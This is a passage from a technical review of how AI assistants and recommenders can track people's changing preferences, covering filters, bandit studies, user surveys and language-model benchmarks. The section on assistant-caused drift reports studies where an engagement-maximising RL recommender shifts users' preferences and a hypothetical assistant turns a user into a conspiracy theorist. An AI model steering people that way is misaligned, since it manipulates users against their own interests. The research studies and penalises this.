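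In a simulated benchmark, Wang and colleagues found that about a third of the missing preferences worth asking about were worth it only because they would be used repeatedly over 20 tasks. A method that valued each question by its benefit to the current task acquired 5 per cent of these preferences, while their method, which adds up the expected future uses, acquired 80 per cent. Asking about every unknown preference scored worse than never asking. Wang and colleagues assume that each user has one fixed hidden profile, so their results support counting future uses but don't test how to discount them for drift.

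Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2022), in *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling*, call the missing quantity "information durability" and use two coins to show why it matters. Heads pays a dollar. The first coin lands heads 99 per cent of the time. The second is equally likely to be one that always lands heads or one that always lands tails, and at each step it has a 99 per cent chance of being replaced by a new coin drawn the same way. One toss reveals how the second coin lands, but that coin has almost always been replaced by the next toss. The best policy is therefore to toss only the first coin, which earns 99 cents per toss on average.

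Thompson sampling, a popular method, draws a guess about each option's reward from its current belief and picks the option with the highest guess. It chooses the second coin about half the time and earns at most 75 cents per toss, even though its prior has the exact rate at which the coin is replaced. A correct drift prior is therefore not enough if the rule for gathering information doesn't account for how soon the information expires. Liu and colleagues instead draw a plausible sequence of future rewards and work out what it implies about the present one. For the second coin, future rewards give almost no information about the present one, so their method assigns little value to trying it.

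### A jump when the filter expects small steps

A drift prior can have the right average rate and still describe the wrong kind of change. Suppose θ jumps from 1.1 to −1.1, as it does when the careful coffee drinker starts to hurry, and the robot uses the Kalman filter with a gain of 0.095. On average its estimate stays positive for six more mornings, so the robot takes the wrong path each time, at a loss of 1.1 per morning or 6.6 in total.

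The penalty for asking a question is only 0.1, but the robot doesn't ask until the seventh morning, when its estimate happens to pass through zero. It waits that long because the filter's reported variance stays at 0.095 throughout, even though the first three prediction errors were each about two standard deviations in the same direction. A changepoint filter would have treated those errors as evidence of a jump and increased its variance, which would have made a question worth asking.

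Li, Shi and colleagues propose two ways to make a Kalman filter recover from jumps sooner while losing less accuracy the rest of the time. One uses a bank of filters that assume different amounts of process noise. The other inflates the predicted variance when the latest observation disagrees strongly with the prediction. They tested both on simulated disturbances to a machine, where inflating the variance unnecessarily doesn't cause an assistant to ask a person a question it didn't need to ask.

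The opposite mistake is to expect jumps from someone whose preferences change gradually. Each time a changepoint filter resets in error, the robot loses what it had learned about θ and has a reason to ask the person again.

### A person who is still learning what they like

A person's choices can also change while the reward parameter θ stays the same. Someone arranging a new desk tries several layouts before finding the most comfortable one. A filter would infer from these changing choices that θ had changed, when only the person's knowledge of θ has changed.

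Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, model this situation. In each round the person requests one of several options, the robot decides which option to carry out, and the person experiences the result. The robot sees the requests but never the rewards. The average reward of each option stays fixed, and the person learns it by trying the options.

If the person already knows the best option and only slips occasionally, the robot can carry out whatever they request most often. Chan and colleagues prove that this rule can fail permanently with a person who is still learning which option is best. For example, a person might have a familiar desk layout that is fairly comfortable and a new one that is usually better. The person tries the new layout on a bad day and goes back to the familiar one. Once the person requests the familiar layout and the robot's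 rule selects it in the same round, both keep choosing it forever, and neither finds out that the new layout is better.

A drift prior wouldn't fix this. It would usefully give less weight to the person's early, poorly informed requests, but all the later requests also favour the familiar layout. The robot has to make the person try other options. Chan and colleagues prove that the average loss shrinks to zero if the robot tries every option occasionally, but less and less often, and otherwise follows the most common request. This result requires that the person most often requests whichever option has been best so far.

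Another experiment simulated people who learned in different ways over 50 rounds with four options, each of which gave a reward of 0 or 1. The table shows how much the robot's help changed the total reward.

| How the simulated person learns | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes the person already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best option so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats after a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
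| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Upper-credible-limit rule, a model of human choice | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index, close to optimal without help | −0.71 | −1.50 |

When the robot's model ignored learning, its help left four of the five people worse off than no help. The model also made the robot overconfident, and after five requests its belief about the true rewards was less accurate than its starting belief for three of the five. Modeling learning incorrectly could also do harm. A robot trained to help someone who uses Thompson sampling lowered the reward by 2.18 for the person who usually picks the best option so far.

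A drift prior could badly mislead a robot helping someone who switches options after every failure. Each of this person's requests shows whether the last option succeeded, but a filter would mistake the constant changes for rapid drift. A robot that uses this information correctly can do nearly as well as the best unassisted learner, even though the person's own strategy is poor.

The comparison robot assumed fixed preferences with occasional slips, so these results don't directly measure the harm from a drift prior. But they show that the explanation for a change in behaviour can matter as much as the speed of the change. All the people were simulated, and Chan and colleagues say the next step is to find out how real people learn.

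### Drift that the assistant causes

The filters so far model drift as independent of the assistant's actions. Suppose the coffee drinker slightly prefers the direct path, with θ = −0.1, but the robot's estimate is 0.2. The robot takes the detour, and each detour makes the person a little fonder of it, raising θ by 0.02. After six detours, the person prefers the detour. The filter's error has shrunk and the robot's record looks good, partly because the detours moved the person's preference toward the robot's mistaken estimate.

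Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, build this dependence into a hidden Markov model. The hidden part is the user's internal state z, which includes their preferences. The recommender shows a list of items s, the user picks one, and the next state depends on both:

P(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, sₜ)

An ordinary filter uses P(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ), which in effect averages over what the recommender has usually shown. This may predict well while the recommender stays the same, but it can fail when the designer introduces a new one, which is when the designer needs to know how users will change.

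The true transition rule is unknown, so the researchers train a neural network on records of past lists and choices. The network outputs a belief about the user's next preferences, and an assumed choice model turns this belief into a prediction of the next choice. To forecast a new recommender's effect, the researchers let it interact with simulated users drawn from the network.

They tested the method on artificial users who gradually adopt preferences that the available items can satisfy more easily. A myopic recommender maximised immediate engagement, and another used reinforcement learning (RL) to maximise engagement over the whole interaction. The table shows how the chosen items scored by three standards: the user's preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations.

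| Standard | Myopic | RL | RL with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The RL recommender got the most engagement by moving users towards preferences that made their choices more predictable. The items they eventually chose had slightly negative value by their initial preferences. A filter that tracked these users perfectly would have supported the 7.49 figure and given no sign of a problem. The myopic recommender moved users in the same direction, but not as far.

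The penalised recommender's objective gives equal weight to all three standards, so its high scores on the last two are partly built in. The penalty still worked when the researchers trained the recommender on the learned user model instead of the true one, which is more informative. The learned model overestimated the unpenalised RL recommender's score by initial preferences (1.28, when the true value was −0.08) but still ranked the penalised recommender higher. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues chose a setting in which RL would be rewarded for shifting preferences, and say that real users probably have more complex dynamics.

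Giving an assistant the right transition rule can also create a danger. An assistant that knows how its actions affect θ can steer a person towards the θ that is easiest to satisfy, whereas one that believes drift is independent of its actions can change people only by accident. In their work on dynamic-reward processes, Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who would hate to become a conspiracy theorist but would enjoy the material once he was one. Showing it to him scores −100 the first time and +100 each time after that. An assistant that maximises Bob's reward as he experiences it will therefore convert him if it expects the interaction to last more than two steps.

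Serving Bob's initial preferences prevents this only if the assistant meets him before he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If he already is one, serving those preferences will keep him one, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in.

### Is it safer to assume too much drift?

*On the Equivalence of the General Covariance Union (GCU) and Minimum Enclosing Ellipsoid (MEE) Problems* (2010) says that engineers typically overestimate variances on purpose because they consider underestimating an error to be worse. The coffee robot example supports this practice. On a morning when the estimate is 0.3, the robot with the fast filter loses 0.1 by asking a question, while the robot with the slow filter loses 0.16 on average without detecting a problem. The fast filter also recovers from a jump within days.

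But an assistant can report its uncertainty correctly and still not be useful. *Linear theory for filtering nonlinear multiscale systems with model error* (2013) points out that a filter can repeat each observation and report the observation noise as its variance, which makes its reported error correct. In the dial example, this filter would have an error of 1, more than ten times that of the correct filter. The person would have to make up for this by answering questions, and in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, asking about everything was worse than never asking. In experiments with forgetting factors, OpTI-BFM's walker could also settle into poor behaviour when it forgot too quickly.

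If the assumed q is only ten times too high or too low, the tracking error is 0.17 either way, compared with 0.095 for the correct filter. Neither filter triggers a question at an estimate of 0.3, and neither should. A designer who is unsure of q can therefore set it a few times too high with little harm, especially if questions are only a small burden and the person's preferences might change suddenly.

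This argument is weaker when the assistant influences the person. A filter with a high q quickly adapts to any new preference, including one the assistant caused, while a filter with a low q keeps the assistant serving the earlier preference for longer. In Bob's case the slower filter might protect him for a while, for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

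## How well does tracking work with real people and language-model assistants?

A drift prior should match how fast people's preferences change, but in most tests of these methods the researchers set that rate themselves. Measuring real drift requires asking the same people the same questions repeatedly and separating changes in their preferences from inconsistency in their answers.

### How often preferences move

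*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks. In seven surveys about two weeks apart, people rated 52 everyday preferences, such as spicy food, crowded places and taking risks, on a seven-point scale. They also described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect. At the next survey, they said whether they had done it and rated the same six preferences again.

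Li and colleagues count an event as changing preferences if between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. Of the 470 events that had happened or were under way and had complete ratings, 17.5 per cent met this definition (95 per cent confidence interval 13 to 22). The figure depends heavily on the threshold. The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of what random error alone would produce.

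| Minimum move | Observed share of events | Share from random error alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 70% | 80% |
| 2 points | 46% | 70% |
| 3 points | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 4 points | 6.6% | 1.6% |

The calculation assumes that nobody's preferences change and that every rating contains an independent error. A standard deviation of about 1.17 points reproduces the 17.5 per cent, but errors of that size would produce far more two-point moves than people made and far fewer four-point moves. A single level of carelessness therefore can't explain the data. A mixture of steady and changed preferences could explain it, as could a mixture of careful and careless participants.

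The dataset could support a better test. Ratings linked to planned events that never took place would show how much people's answers change without the event. Li and colleagues leave these events out of their main estimate. The repeated surveys would also help distinguish lasting changes in preference from careless answers, which usually disappear at the next survey. Participants could also explain ratings that differed from their earlier forecasts by two points or more.

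If every move was a real change, the figures give a rough hazard rate. An average of 2.6 ratings out of six moved in the events that counted, so each linked preference had about a 7.6 per cent chance of a large move per event. With one such event every two weeks, each preference would make a large move about every six months. For someone who drinks one coffee a day, this rate corresponds to a staying probability of about 0.995, whereas the 0.95 in the coffee example implies a change every 20 days.

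The true rate for everyday preferences is probably lower, because participants chose the six preferences they expected the event to affect and some of the moves must be errors. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out events that moved only one preference or all six. The sample was also narrow, since all but one of the 160 participants were under 40 and 139 worked in data annotation or AI training.

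### Change in years of reviews

Recommender systems hold longer records, and their designers have modelled drift in timestamped ratings since at least Koren's work in 2009. These records show people's behaviour rather than their stated preferences, but that behaviour also depends on what they happened to buy or watch.

*SPRInG*, which adapts a language model to one person's writing, includes a measurement of this kind, using dated Amazon reviews and researchers' paper abstracts from 100 people per dataset. It splits each person's history into five consecutive periods. To allow for ordinary inconsistency, it compares the difference between periods with the variation within that history when dates are ignored.

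Reviewers' star-rating distributions differed by 0.040 between the first and last periods, compared with 0.015 for the undated comparison. The difference between the first and second periods was 0.024, so the change grew with time, which random inconsistency wouldn't cause. The topics, wording and tone of the reviews also shifted by more than twice the undated variation.

This is better evidence of lasting change than two surveys can give, but weaker evidence of changed taste. A reviewer who has moved from novels to baby equipment will write about different things and may give different ratings without having changed any opinion. *SPRInG* doesn't assume that every difference is a change of preference. It reports change per period of each person's history, which can't be converted to a monthly rate.

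Conversations with assistants are harder still to interpret because, as Li and colleagues point out, they don't record when or why a preference changed. Many apparent changes may reflect only a change of subject. If a user wants short answers about code and long ones about history, a week of programming questions would look like drift. An assistant that can't distinguish these situational preferences from stable ones will overestimate drift. *Beyond Static Profiles* (2026) offers 10,000 dialogues for testing whether language models can make this distinction.

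### Five hypotheses in plain language

*HyperTrace* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) presents a tracker designed for preferences that depend on the subject. Its belief consists of five weighted descriptions of what the user wants, such as "prefers concise implementation details". When the user picks one of several answers, a language model scores every answer under each description, and the Boltzmann formula turns the scores into choice probabilities. The usual update step then reweights the descriptions.

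This is a particle filter whose particles are sentences. When most of the weight falls on a few descriptions, the system resamples, merges near-duplicates, and prompts the language model for new descriptions about other aspects of the answers.

The mathematical model draws one preference at the start of each session and keeps it fixed until the session ends, as Fern and colleagues do with goals, so there is no predict step within a session. In practice the system is more flexible, because the language model can revise or replace any description after each choice, and a major change of topic starts a new session.

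Between sessions, the system merges its belief into a long-term memory:

new memory weight = (1 − α) × old memory weight + α × weight at the end of the session

α = (1 − e⁻ⁿ) × √(1 − h)

Here n is the number of turns that provided evidence, and h measures how evenly the weight is spread across the five descriptions, from 0 when one has all of it to 1 when all are equal. After five turns that provided evidence, α is 0.84 if one description has a weight of 0.9 and the others share the rest equally. It is 0.48 if the leading description has 0.6, and zero if all five are equal.

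So α acts as an adaptive gain, and a session changes the memory more when its evidence is plentiful and decisive. A Kalman gain also depends on how uncertain the old estimate is and how much time has passed. The formula for α includes neither, so a user who returns after a year gets the same α as one who returns the next morning. Old weights can also fade quickly. With α at 0.48, three sessions reduce an old weight to 14 per cent of its value unless the new sessions support it.

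Shen and colleagues tested the system on 50 users from PRISM and 50 from PersonaMem-v2, a dataset of simulated users. The table gives the share of choices that each method predicted correctly after the first 20 turns. The best alternative on both datasets was Dynamic Cheatsheet, which keeps a short running summary of the user's preferences.

| Dataset | HyperTrace | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
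| PRISM | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| PersonaMem-v2 | 0.38 | 0.30 |

The lead on PRISM is less certain than it looks. The 50 users had 1,206 turns in total, so only about 200 came after a user's twentieth turn. An accuracy measured on about 200 choices has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points.

Skipping turns that contain no useful evidence, such as greetings and typing errors, helped most. These made up 49 per cent of the turns in PRISM, and accuracy fell to 0.51 when the system did not skip them. When the researchers copied session beliefs straight into memory instead of using α, accuracy fell to 0.55, but the system's answers scored higher for similarity to the ones users chose, so the evidence for the gain rule is mixed.

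Tracking also depends heavily on the language model that supplies the choice probabilities. In 30 of 300 scoring tests, the model gave all five descriptions equal support. Shen and colleagues present these tests as checks of consistency, not calibration. If the probabilities are too close together, the belief will move too slowly whatever the value of α.

None of this tests a known change of preference. PRISM's choices come from real people, but nobody measured whether their preferences drifted. This test also left the ratings unchanged, whereas *PEARL* reversed some. Shen and colleagues did test frequent changes of topic, using the 20 PRISM users with the most sessions. Their system predicted 53 per cent of choices, against 42 per cent for Dynamic Cheatsheet. With 80 per cent of the feedback withheld, it still led, with 56 per cent against 46 per cent.

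The main outcome was prediction accuracy. The PRISM participants never saw the adapted answers. A second language model judged whether each adapted answer was closer to the answer the user had chosen than to the closest rejected one. The average difference was slightly positive on PRISM, at 0.07 on a scale of 0 to 5, and negative on PersonaMem-v2, at −0.44.

### Learning only from surprises

*SPRInG* represents a person with an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a language model. At each new period, it ranks the person's latest texts by a drift score and trains the adapter on the top 30 per cent:

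drift score = log(p_base / p_personal) + log(p_base)

Here p_base is the typical probability that the original model gives to each word (or part of a word), and p_personal is the adapted model's. A text with a p_base of 0.30 and a p_personal of 0.20 scores −0.80. A text that the adapted model has already learned, with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.40, scores −1.49, and a garbled one, with 0.05 and 0.03, scores −2.48. The system therefore favours texts that are normal English but unlike what the adapted model predicts for this person.

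This does the opposite of the outlier-resistant filter, which gives surprising evidence less weight. The second term of the score removes gibberish but not well-written one-off texts.

The table shows how well the adapter alone did with different training texts, measured by word overlap with what the person wrote next.

| Texts used for training | Abstracts | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.300 | 0.309 |
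| Random 30% | 0.312 | 0.312 |
| Lowest-scoring 30% | 0.284 | 0.309 |
| Highest-scoring 30% | 0.324 | 0.313 |

For abstracts, half of the improvement over training on all the texts came from using fewer of them, since a random 30 per cent did nearly as well as the selected texts. For reviews, selecting texts by drift score worked almost no better than selecting them at random. The complete system also retrieves relevant old texts, which helped more than selection did. It scored 0.350 on abstracts and 0.326 on reviews, compared with 0.337 and 0.312 for the best alternatives.

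Another comparison in *SPRInG* tests forgetting more directly. By the fourth period, an adapter trained only on the latest period scored 0.318 on abstracts. One trained on the whole history scored 0.282, below the 0.298 of the model without any personal training. Researchers' older work may have been a poor guide to what they would write next, but the second adapter also trained for longer, so overfitting might explain the gap. The two adapters were level on reviews.

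These texts reflect changes in real people, so the test is more natural than one with simulated drift. But word overlap measures how well the system imitates someone, and a person who asks for help with a review may want a better one than they would have written.

### A wine glass halfway through

Few studies ask people whether tracking helped them. Huang and colleagues asked this about a robot that tracked its partner's intentions. In an earlier study, *Time-Varying Preference Bandits for Robot Behavior Personalization* (2024), people compared a service robot's movements and then rated the behaviour it had learned.

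The robot fits weights to the person's answers with a forgetting factor, much as Son and colleagues do for language models. It chooses which pairs of movements to show by adding an uncertainty bonus to the estimated difference in reward between the two movements, so its questions are likely to pair a movement the person would enjoy with one that is clearly worse.

Nine men in their twenties and thirties used a real robot arm that carried an object over a laptop. Halfway through, the experimenters put a fragile object, such as a wine glass, near the robot, and participants said their preferred path changed. At the end, they rated whether the robot's behaviour "matched how I wanted the task to be done". The forgetting method scored significantly higher than a method that assumed fixed preferences and chose questions only for how much information the answers would give. Participants also found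 the forgetting method's questions easier to answer.

The experimenters caused this change, and what the people wanted may not have changed. They probably cared about breakable objects all along, but the robot had no feature for the glass. Its features were the height of its hand, its distances from the laptop and the user, and the length of its path, so it could represent the new situation only as drift.

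The comparison is also hard to interpret because the methods differed both in how they chose questions and in whether they forgot old answers. Testing a version with the same questions and no forgetting would have shown which difference mattered. In simulations with fixed preferences, the forgetting method learned about as fast as the best alternative, so assuming some drift barely slowed learning.

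In a second study, ten people judged simulated throws over 30 rounds, and the forgetting method again scored higher. The researchers expected preferences to shift as people got used to the robot. Participants answered faster as the rounds went on, but practice would have that effect even if their preferences stayed the same.

### An agent that changes its own priorities

Cao, Quan and colleagues (2026) also infer changing weights in *Learning What Matters Now*, but for a simulated agent instead of a person. In one task, the agent waits in a queue for food and must balance its energy against the unfairness of pushing in. In another, it crosses a maze where a deadline may suddenly shorten, hazards may spread, or movement may start to use more energy.

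Dynamic Preference Inference uses the last three states to produce a bell curve over possible weights. It draws several candidates from the curve and acts on the one that has the highest estimated value. The agent reached the goal in 59 per cent of maze runs, while agents with fixed weights or hand-written switching rules reached it in at most 1 per cent. In the queue, it got the food 40 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for the best alternative.

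These are real gains in task performance, but they don't carry over to an assistant, because of how the method treats evidence. It assumes that

P(recent history | weights) is proportional to exp(β × Σ weight × return on that objective)

where β is a positive constant. Weights become more probable when they give a high score to what the agent has recently achieved. This is a sensible way for an agent to choose priorities it can satisfy. But if the coffee robot had just taken the direct path, with a return of 0.3 for clearance and 0.8 for speed, the rule would conclude that the person cares more about speed. The robot would be inferring the person's wishes from its own behaviour. To use the method in an assistant, a designer would have to replace this formula with a model of the person's choices.

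### A life event that implies a new preference

Several benchmarks from 2026 test whether language models notice that a user has changed. The one by Li and colleagues bases its rate of preference change on their survey. A generator writes six months of conversation for each of 360 simulated users, and each life event has a 15 per cent chance of changing two to five related preferences. When mentioning the event, the user doesn't state the new preferences. For example, one user prefers philosophical discussion through questions until she becomes a chief executive, and then prefers direct advice.

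The benchmark has 4,245 questions, and 59 per cent of them concern a changed preference. Each question offers five replies, and when the preference has changed, one reply usually suits the old preference. Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the 25 models tested on the full set, answering 52.8 per cent correctly. Ten models scored below the 20 per cent expected from guessing. This is possible because the researchers kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without the history, so the reply that looks best on its own is usually wrong.

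All 25 models chose the outdated reply more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly among the wrong replies. On average it made up 29.2 per cent of their wrong answers, rather than 25 per cent. Li and colleagues call this a failure to update beliefs, but it accounts for a small part of the low scores. The models got about three quarters of the questions on changed preferences wrong, so the excess amounts to about three questions in a hundred. They did only slightly better on questions about preferences that had never changed (27.9 per cent correct, against 25.1 for changed ones).

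The excess comes mainly from the histories written by o3, an OpenAI model. The outdated reply made up 38 per cent of the errors on those histories, compared with about 25 per cent on histories written by other language models.

A smaller test gives clearer evidence. It used 200 questions about changed preferences and two of the newest models.

| What the model received | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
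|---|---|---|
| The full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations and a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| Its own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

Removing the irrelevant conversations didn't help, so finding the evidence wasn't the main difficulty. Stating the change helped both models, which suggests that they had often failed to infer it from the event. But GPT-6 Astra still got half the questions wrong even when told the new preference. Those errors must come from applying the preference, and no drift prior would fix them.

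On 60 of the questions, individual human annotators were given the old preference and what the user said about the event, and they picked the intended new preference 85 per cent of the time. Their task was easier than the models', though, because they chose among named preferences while the models had to choose among replies.

Searching the history for passages similar to the question made results worse. Claude Opus 4.5's score on changed preferences fell from 52 to 42 per cent when it received ten passages found by keyword instead of the full history. The search found the event behind the change less often than a random draw would have, because a conversation about a promotion, for example, doesn't mention how the user likes advice.

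A Bayes filter should temporarily raise its hazard rate for such an event. With κ = 0.999, the coffee robot needed six direct choices in a row to change its estimate of a careful person's preference. If it learns of an event with a 7.6 per cent chance of changing that preference, it needs only three direct choices when it lowers κ to 0.924 for that one step, and it can keep κ at 0.999 the rest of the time.

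### Benchmarks where nearly everyone changes

Other benchmarks contain much more change than the survey found. *EvoArena* changes about 85 per cent of eligible preferences, each one to five times. Dey and colleagues give about nine in ten simulated users at least one change, and ensure that at least three later sessions touch on the subject. Preference drift is the "primary target" in the instructions for generating *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), which specify new, modified and deleted preferences, with the signs spread through the user's conversations and behaviour.

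The high rate of change is justified, since a benchmark with realistic rates would need very long histories to test even a few changes. But a designer who tunes an assistant's hazard rate to score highest on such a benchmark will set it too high for real users. The survey data would be a safer source for the rate, even though an unknown share of the answers are careless.

Questions about preferences that have not changed can show whether an assistant is too quick to infer a change. They make up 41 per cent of the questions in the benchmark by Li and colleagues. Dey and colleagues use simulated users whose preferences stay the same as a control group.
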